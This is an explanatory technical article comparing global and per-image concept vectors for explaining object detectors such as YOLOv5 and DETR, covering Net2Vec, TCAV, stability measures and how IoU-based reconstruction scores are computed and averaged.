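# Global versus local concept representations for explaining object detectors

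## Object detectors, concept labels and concept vectors

A concept representation is a vector, or list of numbers, that stands for a human idea, such as "car", inside a trained neural network. Researchers use these representations to explain object detectors, which are networks that find and name things in images. A global representation is one vector fitted to a whole dataset of labelled images, while a local representation is fitted to a single image. Both belong to the branch of concept-based explainable AI that examines a network after training without changing its weights.

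An object detector takes an image and returns a list in which each entry has a box (the corners of a rectangle), a class from a fixed set of names, and a score between 0 and 1. PyTorch's download page for one such detector, *YOLOv5*, shows the result for a sample photograph: a person with score 0.87, a tie with 0.69, a second person with 0.62 and a second tie with 0.29. The user chooses the lowest score to accept, so a cut-off of 0.3 would remove the second tie.

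The list doesn't show how the network arrived at it. The network has dozens of layers between the image and the list, and each layer's output for an image is an activation map, a grid of H by W positions with C numbers at every position. Each number belongs to a channel. In a convolutional network, a channel is the output of one filter, a small set of weights that slides across the previous layer's map. The C numbers at one position make up an activation pixel, which can be thought of as a point in a space with C dimensions. A 20 by 20 map with 256 channels is then a cloud of 400 points in 256 dimensions, and the question about "car" becomes where the car points lie in that space.

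### YOLOv5 and DETR

YOLOv5, which Ultralytics released in 2020, is one of two detectors that recur in this research. It is convolutional throughout and consists of a backbone, a neck and a head. The backbone shrinks the image in steps and outputs three feature maps, at strides of 8, 16 and 32. A stride of 8 means one grid position for every 8 by 8 pixels of the image. The neck enlarges the coarser maps and stacks their channels onto those of the finer ones, which gives each position on the fine grid some information about the wider scene. It then passes information from the finer maps back to the coarser ones, again by stacking channels.

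The head turns the three mixed maps into boxes. For an image of 640 by 640 pixels, the maps are grids of 80 by 80, 40 by 40 and 20 by 20 positions, according to MMYOLO's *Algorithm principles and implementation with YOLOv5*, which documents a separate implementation. At each position the head starts from three rectangles of preset shape and computes 85 numbers for each: four for the box, one for whether any object is there, and 80 class scores, one for each class the detector learned from MS COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs. This gives 25,200 candidate boxes per image. The software then discards boxes with low scores and keeps only the best of any that overlap heavily. YOLOv5 is an old model, but YOLO26 still has the same three stages, according to Ultralytics' *YOLO Architecture Explained*.

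DETR, introduced in *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (Carion, Massa and colleagues, 2020), puts a transformer behind a standard convolutional backbone, ResNet-50. The backbone outputs a map with 2,048 channels at one thirty-second of the image's resolution. Another layer reduces the channels to 256, and DETR flattens the map into a sequence and passes it through six encoder layers. Each encoder layer uses self-attention, which updates the values at every position with a weighted mix of the values at all positions. Six decoder layers then start from 100 learned vectors, called object queries, and update them using the encoder's output. Each query yields either a box with a class or "no object". Training matches each labelled object to exactly one query, so DETR learns to detect each object only once and doesn't need a separate step to remove duplicate boxes.

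The table gives the size of the main maps for a 640 by 640 image. The YOLOv5 figures are for the small version, which has half as many channels as the large one, according to its Ultralytics configuration file.

| Map | Grid | Activation pixels | Channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 small, stride 8 | 80 × 80 | 6,400 | 128 |
| YOLOv5 small, stride 16 | 40 × 40 | 1,600 | 256 |
| YOLOv5 small, stride 32 | 20 × 20 | 400 | 512 |
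| DETR, end of backbone | 20 × 20 | 400 | 2,048 |
| DETR, any encoder layer | 20 × 20 | 400 | 256 |

A detector has no single activation map, so anyone looking for a concept has to choose a layer first. On a 20 by 20 grid, a distant car 25 pixels wide is narrower than one position. *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade, 2023), the main study of per-image vectors, uses eight layers of YOLOv5 spread over the backbone and neck. In DETR, it uses a late stage of the backbone, the condensing layer and all six encoder layers.

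The methods described here can be applied to DETR's encoder but not to its decoder, which determines the boxes. An encoder layer's output has one entry per grid position, so it can be reshaped into a grid and used as an activation map like any other. The decoder's output has one entry per object query, and because a query has no fixed place in the image, this output can't be laid over a mask.

Self-attention in DETR's encoder also lets the values of an activation pixel depend on any part of the image, whereas in a convolutional layer they depend on a limited window around the pixel's position. Carion and colleagues plotted the attention of a few points in the last encoder layer and found that it already seemed to separate individual objects.

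### Concept labels and concept vectors

A concept label is a binary mask the size of the image, with a 1 at every pixel that shows the concept and a 0 everywhere else. A label for cars marks every car in a photograph but does not distinguish between them. Researchers choose the concept, which need not be one of the detector's classes. Mikriukov and colleagues also used 165 hand-segmented photographs of capybaras, an animal that was not in the training data of any of their networks.

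A concept vector is a list of C weights $v_1, \dots, v_C$, one per channel of the chosen layer. If $a_k(i,j)$ is the value of channel $k$ at position $(i,j)$, the vector gives that position the sum

$$s(i,j) = \sum_{k=1}^{C} v_k \, a_k(i,j).$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$ maps the sum to a value between 0 and 1, and the position counts as "car" if that value exceeds one half. The resulting mask is the reconstruction, which is compared with the concept label. Activation maps are coarser than images, so Mikriukov and colleagues rescale both the mask and the label to 100 by 100 before the comparison.

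Since $\sigma(0)$ is one half, thresholding the sigmoid at one half is the same as checking whether the sum is positive. The vector defines a flat boundary through the origin of the C-dimensional space, with car on one side and background on the other. The mask depends only on the vector's direction, so doubling all the weights makes the sigmoid values more extreme but doesn't change the mask.

A small neural network on top of the layer would surely draw better masks than a weighted sum, but Schwalbe, Mikriukov and colleagues (2025), in *On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs*, give a reason to use the weighted sum. The raw photograph already contains the information needed to find the car, so a strong enough decoder could find it even in a layer that merely copied its input. A weighted sum is too weak to do that, so if it succeeds, the layer must already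 have separated the car from the background. Failure is harder to interpret, because the layer may hold the concept in a form that no weighted sum can pick out.

The weights spread over all channels because a single channel usually responds to several unrelated things, and a concept usually affects several channels.

### A reconstruction by hand

Take a layer with two channels and a 3 by 3 grid. The numbers are invented. For one photograph the channels have the values

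$$a_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 3 & 2 \\ 0 & 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad a_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 3 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 & 3 \end{pmatrix},$$

and the car fills the four positions at the lower right. Let the concept vector be $(2, -1)$: channel 1 counts double in favour of "car", channel 2 counts against it. The centre position has the activation pixel $(3, 1)$, so its sum is $2 \cdot 3 - 1 \cdot 1 = 5$. The same sum at all nine positions, then the sigmoid, then the cut at one half give

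$$s = \begin{pmatrix} -2 & -1 & -1 \\ 1 & 5 & 3 \\ -1 & 2 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad \sigma(s) \approx \begin{pmatrix} 0.12 & 0.27 & 0.27 \\ 0.73 & 0.99 & 0.95 \\ 0.27 & 0.88 & 0.27 \end{pmatrix}, \quad \text{mask} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The concept label is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The reconstruction correctly identifies three of the four car positions, misses the one in the corner, and wrongly includes the middle-left position. The predicted and labelled areas share three positions and together cover five, so the intersection over union (IoU), the usual score, is 3/5.

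The vector $(4, -1)$ recovers the missing corner but also marks the top middle as car, so the IoU rises only to 4/6, the highest any vector can reach here. The missed corner and the top middle have the same activation pixel, $(1, 3)$, so every vector gives them the same weighted sum, although only the corner is car. The false position at the middle left has the activation pixel $(1, 1)$, and the car position below the centre has exactly twice that, $(2, 2)$. Their weighted sums always have the same sign, so any vector that marks the car position also marks the false one. Better fitting cannot remove these errors, because they come from the layer and from the restriction to weighted sums.

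A second photograph shows a distant car. The car's positions have the activation pixel $(1, 3)$, and those of a shopfront behind it have $(2, 1)$. The vector $(2, -1)$ gets this image exactly wrong: the car's sum is $-1$ and the shopfront's is 3. The vector $(-1, 1)$ gets it exactly right, with 2 for the car and $-1$ for the shopfront, but would be useless on the first photograph, where $(2, 1)$ was part of the car. Each image has a vector that works fairly well for it, but a single vector for both must be less accurate on at least one of them.

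### Two meanings of "local"

In the older sense used in explainable AI, a "local" explanation accounts for a single output. For the box scored 0.87 for person, it might be a heatmap of the pixels that raised the score. Mikriukov and colleagues use "local" this way when they review the field, but they also use it for their own vectors, local concept embeddings (LoCEs), which are each fitted to a single image.

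If a detector finds two of the three cars in a street scene, explaining each detection separately gives two results, one per box. Fitting a vector to the image instead gives a single result for "car", which covers all three cars because the concept label marks all three. The formula for the vector uses only the activation map and the hand-drawn mask, not the detector's boxes or scores. A concept vector can therefore exist for an object the detector missed, and a good vector is not evidence that the detector found the object or used the concept to find it. From here on, "local representation" always means a vector fitted to one image.

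### The question, and why carmakers care

Global vectors came first, and Net2Vec, the standard method for fitting them, is still the usual point of comparison. Net2Vec assumes that a concept's activation pixels lie in roughly the same direction in every image, which is not true of the two toy photographs. This raises the question of whether one vector per concept can reconstruct the labels of individual images and, if not, what is lost.

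Developers of driving systems write safety requirements in terms of people, vehicles and animals, but the network they must check consists of millions of weights. Concept vectors are one of the few ways to connect the two, and the car industry has helped develop them. Mikriukov did the work on local vectors partly at Continental, a large supplier of car parts. If a network represents near and distant cars separately, a single vector for "car" can get a respectable average score despite a poor result on the distant ones. An engineer who sees only the average may conclude that the network represents cars well.

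The background can cause a similar problem. Schwalbe and colleagues give the example of large animals, which photographs mostly show against vegetation and rarely on a road. A concept vector for such an animal may rely partly on the vegetation. It would then do well on ordinary test images, and a weakness in detecting deer on the road could go unnoticed.

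## Fitting one vector to a whole dataset

The simplest concept vector has a single 1 and zeros everywhere else, so one channel alone represents the concept, such as cars. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) looked for such channels in *Network Dissection*. To do this, they assembled BRODEN, a collection of more than 60,000 images with labels for 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and whole scenes.

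For each channel, they found the cut-off that only 0.5% of its values exceed across all positions in all images. They enlarged each channel's map to image size, applied the cut-off, and compared the resulting mask with the concept labels. Fong and Vedaldi (2018) reused this procedure as a baseline in *Net2Vec*, with small changes. They applied the cut-off before enlarging the map, and they picked the best channel for each concept on one part of the data and scored it on another.

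Such a strict cut-off leaves few positions. Fong and Vedaldi worked mostly with AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, whose fifth convolutional layer has a 13 by 13 grid of positions. On average, a channel in that layer passes its cut-off at 0.85 positions per image. For dogs and trains, the best channel's mask had no overlap with the object in many images, often because no position passed the cut-off.

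The layer also has only 256 channels for the 682 concepts that have masks in BRODEN, too few for each concept to have its own. *Supplementary Materials for 'Net2Vec'* (Fong and Vedaldi) lists 13 channels that each fit several concepts. One overlaps with pool tables, swimming pools and aquariums at an IoU of 0.26 to 0.31, presumably because all three are flat stretches of blue or green. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Nick Cammarata, October 2026) and *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic, November 2026) dispute the view that single units in language models usually mix unrelated concepts.

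### Net2Vec

Fong and Vedaldi's own method gives every channel a weight and fits all the weights together. For one concept and one layer, it goes like this:

1. Run the network on every training image that contains the concept, and record the layer's activation map. The network's own weights stay fixed.
2. Replace each channel value by 1 if it exceeds the channel's 0.5% cut-off, and by 0 otherwise.
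3. At each position, add up the weights of the channels that are 1 and apply the sigmoid.
4. Compare the result with the concept label and shift the weights slightly to reduce the error, using 64 images at a time.
5. Go through the whole training set 30 times.

Written as a formula, the predicted mask for image $x$ is

$$M(x; w) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{k} w_k \, \mathbb{1}[A_k(x) > T_k]\Big),$$

where $A_k$ is the map of channel $k$, $T_k$ is its cut-off, and the bracket is 1 where the condition holds and 0 elsewhere.

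The second step discards a lot of information. With 256 channels that are each "on" 0.5% of the time, an average position has 1.3 channels on. Where no channel is on, the weighted sum is always 0, so no choice of weights can label that position "car". Later versions mostly skip this step and weight the raw channel values, as in the formula for $s(i,j)$ above. Schwalbe and colleagues list preprocessing that needs less computation among the improvements to Net2Vec that they build on.

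Because the first step selects only images that contain the concept, the fit takes into account only background that occurs alongside it. A vector for "car" has to separate cars from roads and shopfronts but not from, say, kitchens.

A weighted sum of all the channels was at least as good as the best single channel for 91.6% of concepts in AlexNet's first convolutional layer and 75.7% in the fifth. Fong and Vedaldi found that the exceptions were mostly concepts with only 10 to 100 training images, or objects that fill less than 1% of the image on average, which is less than two positions on a 13 by 13 grid.

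They also tested how many channels it takes to represent a concept. After fitting all the weights, they kept only the channels whose weights were largest in absolute value and fitted new weights for those. In the fifth layer, the average score peaked at 16 channels for objects, 8 for parts and materials, and 128 for colours. Scores could fall with more channels because the extra weights made the fit less stable and more prone to overfitting, even though it could in principle have set them to zero. Among objects, scores for aeroplanes and sofas kept rising with more channels, while those for birds and cows peaked early and then fell slightly.

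In their study of per-image vectors, Mikriukov and colleagues also compare against a cut-down Net2Vec, made by setting all except the largest weights to zero. The remaining weights were fitted when the other channels could still offset their errors, so this version is likely to do worse than one with refitted weights.

Having one vector per concept makes concepts easy to compare. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. In AlexNet's fifth layer, the vector closest to "dog" is "cat", with a cosine of 0.81, followed by "horse" and "muzzle" at 0.73. Fong and Vedaldi also added and subtracted vectors. "Grass" plus "blue" minus "green" comes closest to "sky", but the cosine is only 0.17, so the two are nearly at right angles.

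### The objective, and a missing minus sign

Fitting needs a single number for how wrong a mask is. Fong and Vedaldi minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(w) = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{x} \sum_{i,j} \Big[ \alpha \, M_{ij} \, c_{ij} + (1-\alpha)(1 - M_{ij})(1 - c_{ij}) \Big],$$

where $N$ is the number of images, $M_{ij}$ is the predicted value at a pixel, and $c_{ij}$ is the concept label's value there. The first term in the bracket counts concept pixels that the mask includes, and the second counts background pixels that it leaves out. The bracket therefore measures agreement, and the minus sign in front turns agreement into a loss.

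The number $\alpha$ compensates for the rarity of most concepts. Suppose a concept fills 1% of every image. If all pixels counted equally, an empty mask would be correct on 99% of them, so a vector could score well without detecting the concept. Fong and Vedaldi set $1-\alpha$ to the average share of the image that the concept fills, here 0.01, so that each concept pixel counts 99 times as much as a background pixel. An empty mask and a mask that covers the whole image then each get exactly half the agreement of a perfect mask.

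This balances concept against background but not one car against another. A nearby car that covers 10,000 pixels counts a hundred times as much as a distant car that covers 100. A vector can therefore improve on the objective by getting slightly better at nearby cars, even if it gets much worse at distant ones.

Mikriukov and colleagues use the same loss for their per-image vectors, but they print it without the minus sign and then say to minimise it. The bracket is largest for a perfect mask and 0 for one that marks everything except the car, so minimising the loss as printed would produce the inverted mask. The minus sign appears in both the preprint and the published conference version of Fong and Vedaldi's paper.

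The missing minus sign is almost certainly a slip in notation, and a common one in this literature. Continental's *Net2VecLoss*, the documentation for a rewritten version of the loss in the company's software library, also omits it. Continental's *BalancedBCELoss*, the entry for ordinary cross-entropy, does the same, even though its code calls a standard PyTorch function that includes the sign. Fong and Vedaldi also drop it from a different loss in their supplement. The example masks that Mikriukov and colleagues published cover the objects and not their surroundings, which would be impossible if they had minimised the formula as printed. Anyone who programs the method from the paper has to put the minus sign back.

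Another oddity, with more practical consequences, is that Fong and Vedaldi call their loss a binary cross-entropy, the standard loss for yes-or-no predictions, but their formula leaves out the logarithm of the predicted value. A car position with a weighted sum of $-5$ has a sigmoid of 0.007, when it should be close to 1. Under cross-entropy, the slope of the loss with respect to the sum has size $1 - \sigma(s)$, or 0.99, so the position strongly affects the weights. Without the logarithm, the slope has size $\sigma(s)(1-\sigma(s))$, or 0.0066, which is about 150 times smaller, so the fit does little to correct positions that it has got very wrong. If the network represents most cars in a dataset similarly and a few quite differently, those few will have little influence once the weights have settled on the majority.

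Mikriukov and colleagues also note that cross-entropy with a weighted sum is convex, so the fit can't get stuck in a minimum other than the lowest one. The Net2Vec loss doesn't guarantee this. They kept the Net2Vec loss so that their vectors would be comparable with Net2Vec's, but suggest that later work use cross-entropy or the Dice loss, which is based on overlap.

### What a single vector assumes

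Suppose one vector has to separate car from background in both toy photographs from the first section. Let the second photograph also have nine positions, one of them car, with the activation pixel $(1, 3)$, and eight of them shopfront, with $(2, 1)$. Cars then fill 5 of the 18 positions in the two photographs, so $\alpha = 13/18$. Measured in eighteenths, each correct car position scores 13 and each correct background position scores 5, so a perfect vector would score 130.

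Suppose the weights are large enough for the sigmoid to be almost exactly 0 or 1. Only the direction of the vector matters then, and in two dimensions one can simply try them all. The three best kinds of direction are

| Vector | Points out of 130 | IoU, first photograph | IoU, second photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(4, -1)$ | 80 | 4/6 | 1/9 |
| $(-2, 3)$ | 79 | 2/9 | 1 |
| $(2, -5)$ | 78 | 1/4 | 0 |

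The winner does as well as possible on the first photograph but marks all of the second as car, while the runner-up is perfect on the second and poor on the first. The two directions represent "car" in this layer completely differently, yet their scores differ by only one point, so one more photograph of either kind could change the outcome. The runner-up has a higher average IoU than the winner (0.61 against 0.39) because the loss and the IoU weigh errors differently. All three directions are also local optima, since turning the vector slightly either way, into the neighbouring range of directions, lowers the score, so a fit that starts near one of them can stay there.

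Fitting one vector makes sense if this sort of conflict is rare. According to Mikriukov and colleagues, global methods assume that the best vectors for individual images would form one compact group, with the global vector in the middle. They expect this assumption to fail most often in early layers, where the network has not yet merged the different appearances of an object.

The assumption is slightly stronger than good masks require. The activation pixels for near and distant cars could form two separate groups and still lie on the same side of one flat boundary, with all the background on the other side. A single vector would then reconstruct both groups well, though it would not show that there are two. Accuracy drops only when the groups need different boundaries, as in the toy example.

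### Curved boundaries

In 2022, Crabbé and van der Schaar introduced concept activation regions, which replace the flat boundary, which can be too rigid, with a curved one. They collect examples with and without the concept, record the network's activations for each, and fit a classifier that uses a kernel, a function that measures how close two points are. A new example counts as "car" if, roughly, it is closer to the car examples than to the others. The region can have any shape and can consist of several separate pieces, so it can include one group of near cars and another of distant ones. They designed the method to handle such sub-concepts.

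Mikriukov and colleagues object that a region still needs a border. If a network represents some trucks just as it represents some cars, no border can separate those examples, even a curved one. A region also has no direction, so one can't compute the cosine similarity between "car" and "truck" or add and subtract concepts.

Success with a more flexible classifier also tells us less about the network. Schwalbe and colleagues used a weighted sum for this reason, since a powerful enough readout would find the car in the raw photograph. With kernels, flexibility depends on width. A broad kernel treats distant points as fairly close, so the boundary is nearly flat. With a narrow kernel, the classifier does little more than check whether an example nearly matches one from training, which it could do in nearly any layer. Somewhere between the two, the classifier starts recognizing the concept itself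 instead of measuring what the network represents, and nobody has a principled way to say where.

Another advantage of a weighted sum is that it is the same operation as a convolution with a 1 by 1 filter, and every convolutional layer begins by taking weighted sums over the previous layer's channels. If a concept vector can separate the cars, a single filter in the next layer could too. There may be no filter that does so, but the rest of the network could use the information straight away. The network might need several more layers to separate a region made of scattered pieces.

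### Vectors for whole images

Like Net2Vec, published the same year, *Testing with Concept Activation Vectors* (TCAV; Kim et al., 2018) produces a "concept vector", but it needs no masks. TCAV fits a linear classifier to separate a set of images that contain the concept from a set that do not. *Locally Testing Model Detections for Semantic Global Concepts* (Motzkus, Mikriukov et al., 2024) gives the example of a support vector machine, which places its flat boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side. The concept vector is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the images with the concept.

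The classifier takes the whole activation map as input. For a 20 by 20 map with 256 channels, its vector has 102,400 weights, compared with 256 for Net2Vec's. It classifies each image as car or no car but produces no mask to compare with a concept label. Concept activation regions also classify whole examples, so they share this limit. Kim and colleagues wanted the vector mainly to measure how strongly an output of the network responds to the concept, which didn't require locating the car in the image.

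Motzkus and colleagues applied TCAV and Net2Vec to two detectors, SSD and Faster R-CNN. They averaged TCAV's weights over all positions, leaving one per channel, so that both methods gave vectors of the same length. They also tried PatCAV, a variant that addresses a weakness of all classifier-based vectors, including Net2Vec's: a classifier can give weight to channels that don't respond to the concept. For example, if channel 1 responds to cars and bright light, and channel 2 responds only to bright light, the best classifier subtracts channel 2 from channel 1, with weights $(1, -1)$. The negative weight only cancels the light, but someone reading it might think that channel 2 responds to the absence of cars. PatCAV instead measures how each channel varies with the concept and gets a vector in the direction $(1, 0)$. In its simplest form, this vector is the average activation with the concept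 minus the average without it. It shows more accurately how the layer responds to a car, although the classifier's vector is better for detecting one.

### Whether the same data give the same vector

Ideally, fitting a vector for "car" twice would give the same vector. The second fit may start from different random weights or use a different sample of images, and Kim and colleagues had already noticed that the results can vary. *Evaluating the Stability of Semantic Concept Representations in CNNs for Robust Explainability* (Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues, 2023) studied this problem in six convolutional networks, including object detectors.

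They fitted TCAV vectors $N$ times for each concept and layer and combined two measurements into one score:

$$\text{stability} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} F_1(v_i)}_{\text{separability}} \times \underbrace{\frac{2}{N(N-1)} \sum_{j<i} \cos(v_i, v_j)}_{\text{consistency}}.$$

Separability is how well the vectors classify test images, measured with the F1 score, which is high only if a classifier finds most of the true cases and raises few false alarms. The negative examples come from all the other concepts together, whereas Kim and colleagues used one other concept picked at random, which is often easier to separate. Consistency is the average cosine similarity between vectors over all pairs of runs. Stability is the product of separability and consistency, so a high score on one does not make up for a low score on the other. For example, an F1 of 0.9 and an average cosine of 0.5 give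 a stability of only 0.45.

Two vectors can both classify well and still point in quite different directions. With 102,400 weights and perhaps a hundred images, an enormous number of flat boundaries separate the two sets, and which one the fit finds depends on chance. This is consistent with the main result for both detectors and classifiers, that averaging the activations to shorten the vector can make it more stable. The study also varied the number of training images, the size of the network, and how abstract the concept was, and it presents the method partly as a way to choose a layer and a vector length. Net2Vec already uses the shorter vector, with only one weight per channel, because it treats each position as a separate example.

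To apply TCAV to detectors, Mikriukov and colleagues left the fitting of the vectors unchanged. They had to change only the second half of the method, which relates a vector to an output, because a detector has many outputs per image, whereas a classifier has one set.

A stable vector can still describe many images badly. Linear fits vary little from one training set to the next. In the later work on per-image vectors, Mikriukov and colleagues found that sets of only 50 to 100 images were large enough to average out the smaller sub-concepts. Fitting "car" to ten different sets of that size would probably give ten similar vectors, all dominated by the same common kind of car and none representing the distant cars.

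### Successors, and dictionaries without labels

Researchers still use Net2Vec. In the 2025 version of their paper on per-image vectors, Mikriukov and colleagues treat it as the state of the art for reconstructing a concept's mask with one vector, and note that its successors were not designed to improve the reconstruction. Schwalbe and colleagues built on it in 2025 to test more than 50 concepts in seven networks. Most changes to the method have been in details such as the preprocessing and the choice of loss.

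The bigger departure is to do without concept labels. Drawing masks takes a lot of work, so Mikriukov and colleagues reduced it in their stability study by using Invertible Concept Extraction (ICE), which searches the activations for recurring patterns. ICE approximates the activation pixels of many images as weighted sums of a small set of vectors, with no negative weights. It then highlights where each vector is strong in each image. A person looks at the highlighted patches and names the pattern if they show something meaningful. The named patches then serve as training examples for TCAV. For detectors, ICE had to estimate how much each pattern matters once per box instead of once per image.

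Sparse autoencoders work on a similar principle with a much larger set of vectors, often called a dictionary. Training finds a dictionary from which each activation can be rebuilt using only a few entries, in the hope that each entry will stand for one recognisable thing. The method became popular through work on language models and has since been applied to vision models. OSU NLP Group's *Module contrib.semseg*, for instance, documents code that uses it on DINOv2, a general-purpose vision transformer. The code trains a linear readout to label each region of photographs from the ADE20K dataset, then changes the activations along chosen dictionary entries to see how the labels change. Although DINOv2 is not a detector, the same training applies to a detector's activation pixels, because they are also lists of numbers.

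A dictionary could in principle avoid the conflict in the toy example by having one entry for near cars and another for distant ones. Each entry is still a global vector, since it has the same weights for every image. And because training doesn't use the label "car", the entries may not match it. One entry might cover wheels of all kinds, and another anything shiny on a road. Someone who needs to check a requirement about cars would still have to work out which entries to combine, and would need labelled images to test the combination.

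## Measuring how well a vector reconstructs a concept label

The usual score for a reconstruction is its intersection over union (IoU) with the concept label, also known as the Jaccard index:

$$\text{IoU}(M, c) = \frac{|M \cap c|}{|M \cup c|}.$$

The numerator counts the pixels in both the reconstruction $M$ and the label $c$, and the denominator counts the pixels in at least one of them. Suppose the label has 10 pixels, the reconstruction has 12, and they share 8. Together they cover 10 + 12 − 8 = 14 pixels, so the IoU is 8/14, or about 0.57. The mask finds 80% of the car, but its IoU is lower because the four false pixels count against it as well as the two missed ones. Background that the mask correctly leaves out doesn't count, so an empty mask scores 0.

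Some papers use the Dice score, which divides twice the shared area by the sum of the two areas. For the same masks, this gives 16/22, or 0.73. Dice and IoU always rank masks for the same label in the same order, but the Dice score is higher when the overlap is partial.

If a reconstruction is the same size as a square object but shifted sideways by a ninth of its width, the IoU is 0.8. A shift of three sevenths lowers the IoU to 0.4, and the mask then misses 43% of the square. Mikriukov and colleagues nevertheless remark that the eye barely notices the difference between 0.4 and 0.8, which may be true of small objects in small pictures.

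### Why small objects score lower

The same shift lowers IoU more for a small mask than for a large one. When a 2 by 2 mask is one pixel off from its label, the two share 2 of the 6 pixels they cover, for an IoU of 0.33. A 10 by 10 mask with the same shift shares 90 of 110, for 0.82. Schwalbe (2021), in *Verification of Size Invariance in DNN Activations using Concept Embeddings*, warns of this effect and adds that coarse activation maps also lower the score.

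These two problems compound each other. If a layer has a 20 by 20 grid and masks are compared at 100 by 100 pixels, each grid position covers 5 by 5 pixels, so a mask that is off by half a position is off by 2.5 pixels. This reduces the IoU to 0.88 for a car 40 pixels wide and to 0.60 for a car 10 pixels wide. Enlarging the map smoothly recovers some of the loss, but we would still expect lower scores on distant cars even if the network represented all cars equally well.

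### Averaging over images

Suppose a vector gets an overlap of 80 out of 100 pixels on one photograph and 0 out of 10 on another. The average of the two IoUs is 0.40, but pooling the pixels first gives 80/110, or 0.73. Pooling weights each photograph by the size of its object, so a vector can miss nearly every distant car and still score well.

Fong and Vedaldi pool across images and call the result "set IoU". They also computed scores for single images, and noticed that the best single channel scores 0 on many photographs of dogs and trains. They write that set IoU does not consider such images. This is slightly too strong, because the missed pixels enlarge the union, though very little if the object is small.

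The score also depends on which images are included. Bau and colleagues pool over every image that has labels of the same kind as the concept, so for "car" they include images with labelled objects but no car. A channel that responds to both cars and kitchens therefore scores lower because of the kitchens. Fong and Vedaldi include only images that contain the concept. A per-image average needs the same restriction, because in a photograph without a car the IoU is 0 if any pixel is marked and 0/0 if none is. With this restriction, a high score is possible however many false alarms occur in photographs without cars.

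Schwalbe pools within batches of images and averages across the batches. Mikriukov and colleagues average over single images. They also use the name "set intersection over union", but their formula covers one mask at a time. Pooling remains common in work on single channels. For example, *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) pools over its dataset and reports mean scores between 0.08 and 0.27 for one range of activations, depending on the method. Such pooled scores are not comparable with a per-image average of 0.69.

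### Where to cut

Before there is a mask to score, someone has to choose the sigmoid value above which a position counts as "car". The hand-worked reconstruction in the first section, with the vector $(2, -1)$, used one half. Other cuts give other masks:

| Cut between | Positions marked | IoU |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0.12 | 9 | 4/9 |
| 0.12 and 0.27 | 8 | 4/8 |
| 0.27 and 0.73 | 4 | 3/5 |
| 0.73 and 0.88 | 3 | 3/4 |
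| 0.88 and 0.95 | 2 | 2/4 |
| 0.95 and 0.99 | 1 | 1/4 |

With the cut fixed at one half, the IoU is 0.60. The maximum IoU, which uses the cut that best matches the label, is 0.75. A third measure, the area under the curve of IoU against the cut, is 0.56.

The maximum of 0.75 is higher than 4/6, the most that any vector could reach on this photograph with the cut at one half. A cut of 0.8 requires a weighted sum above 1.4 instead of above 0, so the boundary no longer has to pass through the origin. Maximum IoU therefore adds one adjustable number and sets it using the label being reconstructed. Schwalbe also allows an offset, but fits it on training images along with the weights.

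A less obvious weakness of the area is that it depends on the scale of the weights. Dividing both weights by ten changes neither the mask at one half nor the maximum IoU, but it moves all the sigmoid values towards one half, and the area falls from 0.56 to 0.29. Multiplying the weights by ten raises it to 0.60. In the 2023 version of their work, Mikriukov and colleagues report both measures for a YOLOv5 layer, and for one category the Net2Vec vector has a maximum IoU of 0.62 and an area of 0.22. They correctly take a larger area to mean that the choice of threshold matters less, but if the values come straight from the sigmoid, a vector can get a larger area just by being longer.

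They abbreviate this area as AUC, which usually means something else. In *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (2023), for example, it is the chance that a unit responds more strongly to a random image with the concept than to one without it. That measure needs no threshold or mask. It mostly rises and falls with IoU, but in one example the concepts with the highest AUC, such as "throne room" and "fur", had images that looked much alike, while those with the highest IoU, such as "nursery" and "attic", did not.

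The main papers combine these choices as follows.

| Work | Averaging | Cut |
|---|---|---|
| Bau and colleagues | pooled, including images without the concept | top 0.5% of a channel's values |
| Fong and Vedaldi | pooled over images with the concept; also per image | one half for weighted sums |
| Schwalbe | pooled within batches, then averaged | one half |
| Mikriukov and colleagues, 2023 | per image, then averaged | best cut; area over all cuts |
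| Mikriukov and colleagues, 2025 | per image, then averaged | one half |

For a fair comparison, the 2025 version also applies its threshold of one half to single channels. A channel with a weight of 1 then marks every position where its value is positive, which can be far more than the 0.5% that Bau and colleagues allowed. Its single-channel scores therefore come from a different rule than theirs.

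### Resolution, exclusions and failed fits

In 2023, Mikriukov and colleagues excluded objects that fill less than 2.5% or more than 80% of their image, to avoid cases where no activation, or every activation, fits the label. The lower limit is 10 positions on a 20 by 20 grid. The 2025 version must include much smaller objects, because some of its labels had no pixels left after being shrunk to 50 by 50, where one pixel is 0.04% of the image. Including these smaller objects would by itself make the 2025 scores lower.

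A fit to a vanished label can only score 0, and the 2025 averages include these zeros and those from other failures, which can lower the averages considerably. In the last layer of YOLOv5's backbone, per-image vectors average 0.55 at 100 by 100, against about 0.70 in the two earlier backbone layers tested. But 22.2% of the fits in that last layer failed, so the rest must average 0.55/0.778, or 0.71, which is about the same as the average in the earlier layers. In the first tested layer of Swin, an image classifier built from transformer blocks, the average is 0.02 and 96.7% of the fits failed. The few successful fits there average roughly 0.6, though because of rounding the figure could be anywhere from about 0.45 to 0.75.

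Leaving the failures out would be worse, since they are probably the hardest images. It would be better to report the failure rate next to the average, as Mikriukov and colleagues do when they test different settings. Without it, the effect of changing the resolution is hard to interpret. In the same YOLOv5 layer, raising the resolution from 50 by 50 to 200 by 200 increases the overall average from 0.37 to 0.62 because fewer fits fail, while the average of the successful fits falls from about 0.77 to 0.66. The higher resolution keeps more small objects and makes errors at the edges easier to detect.

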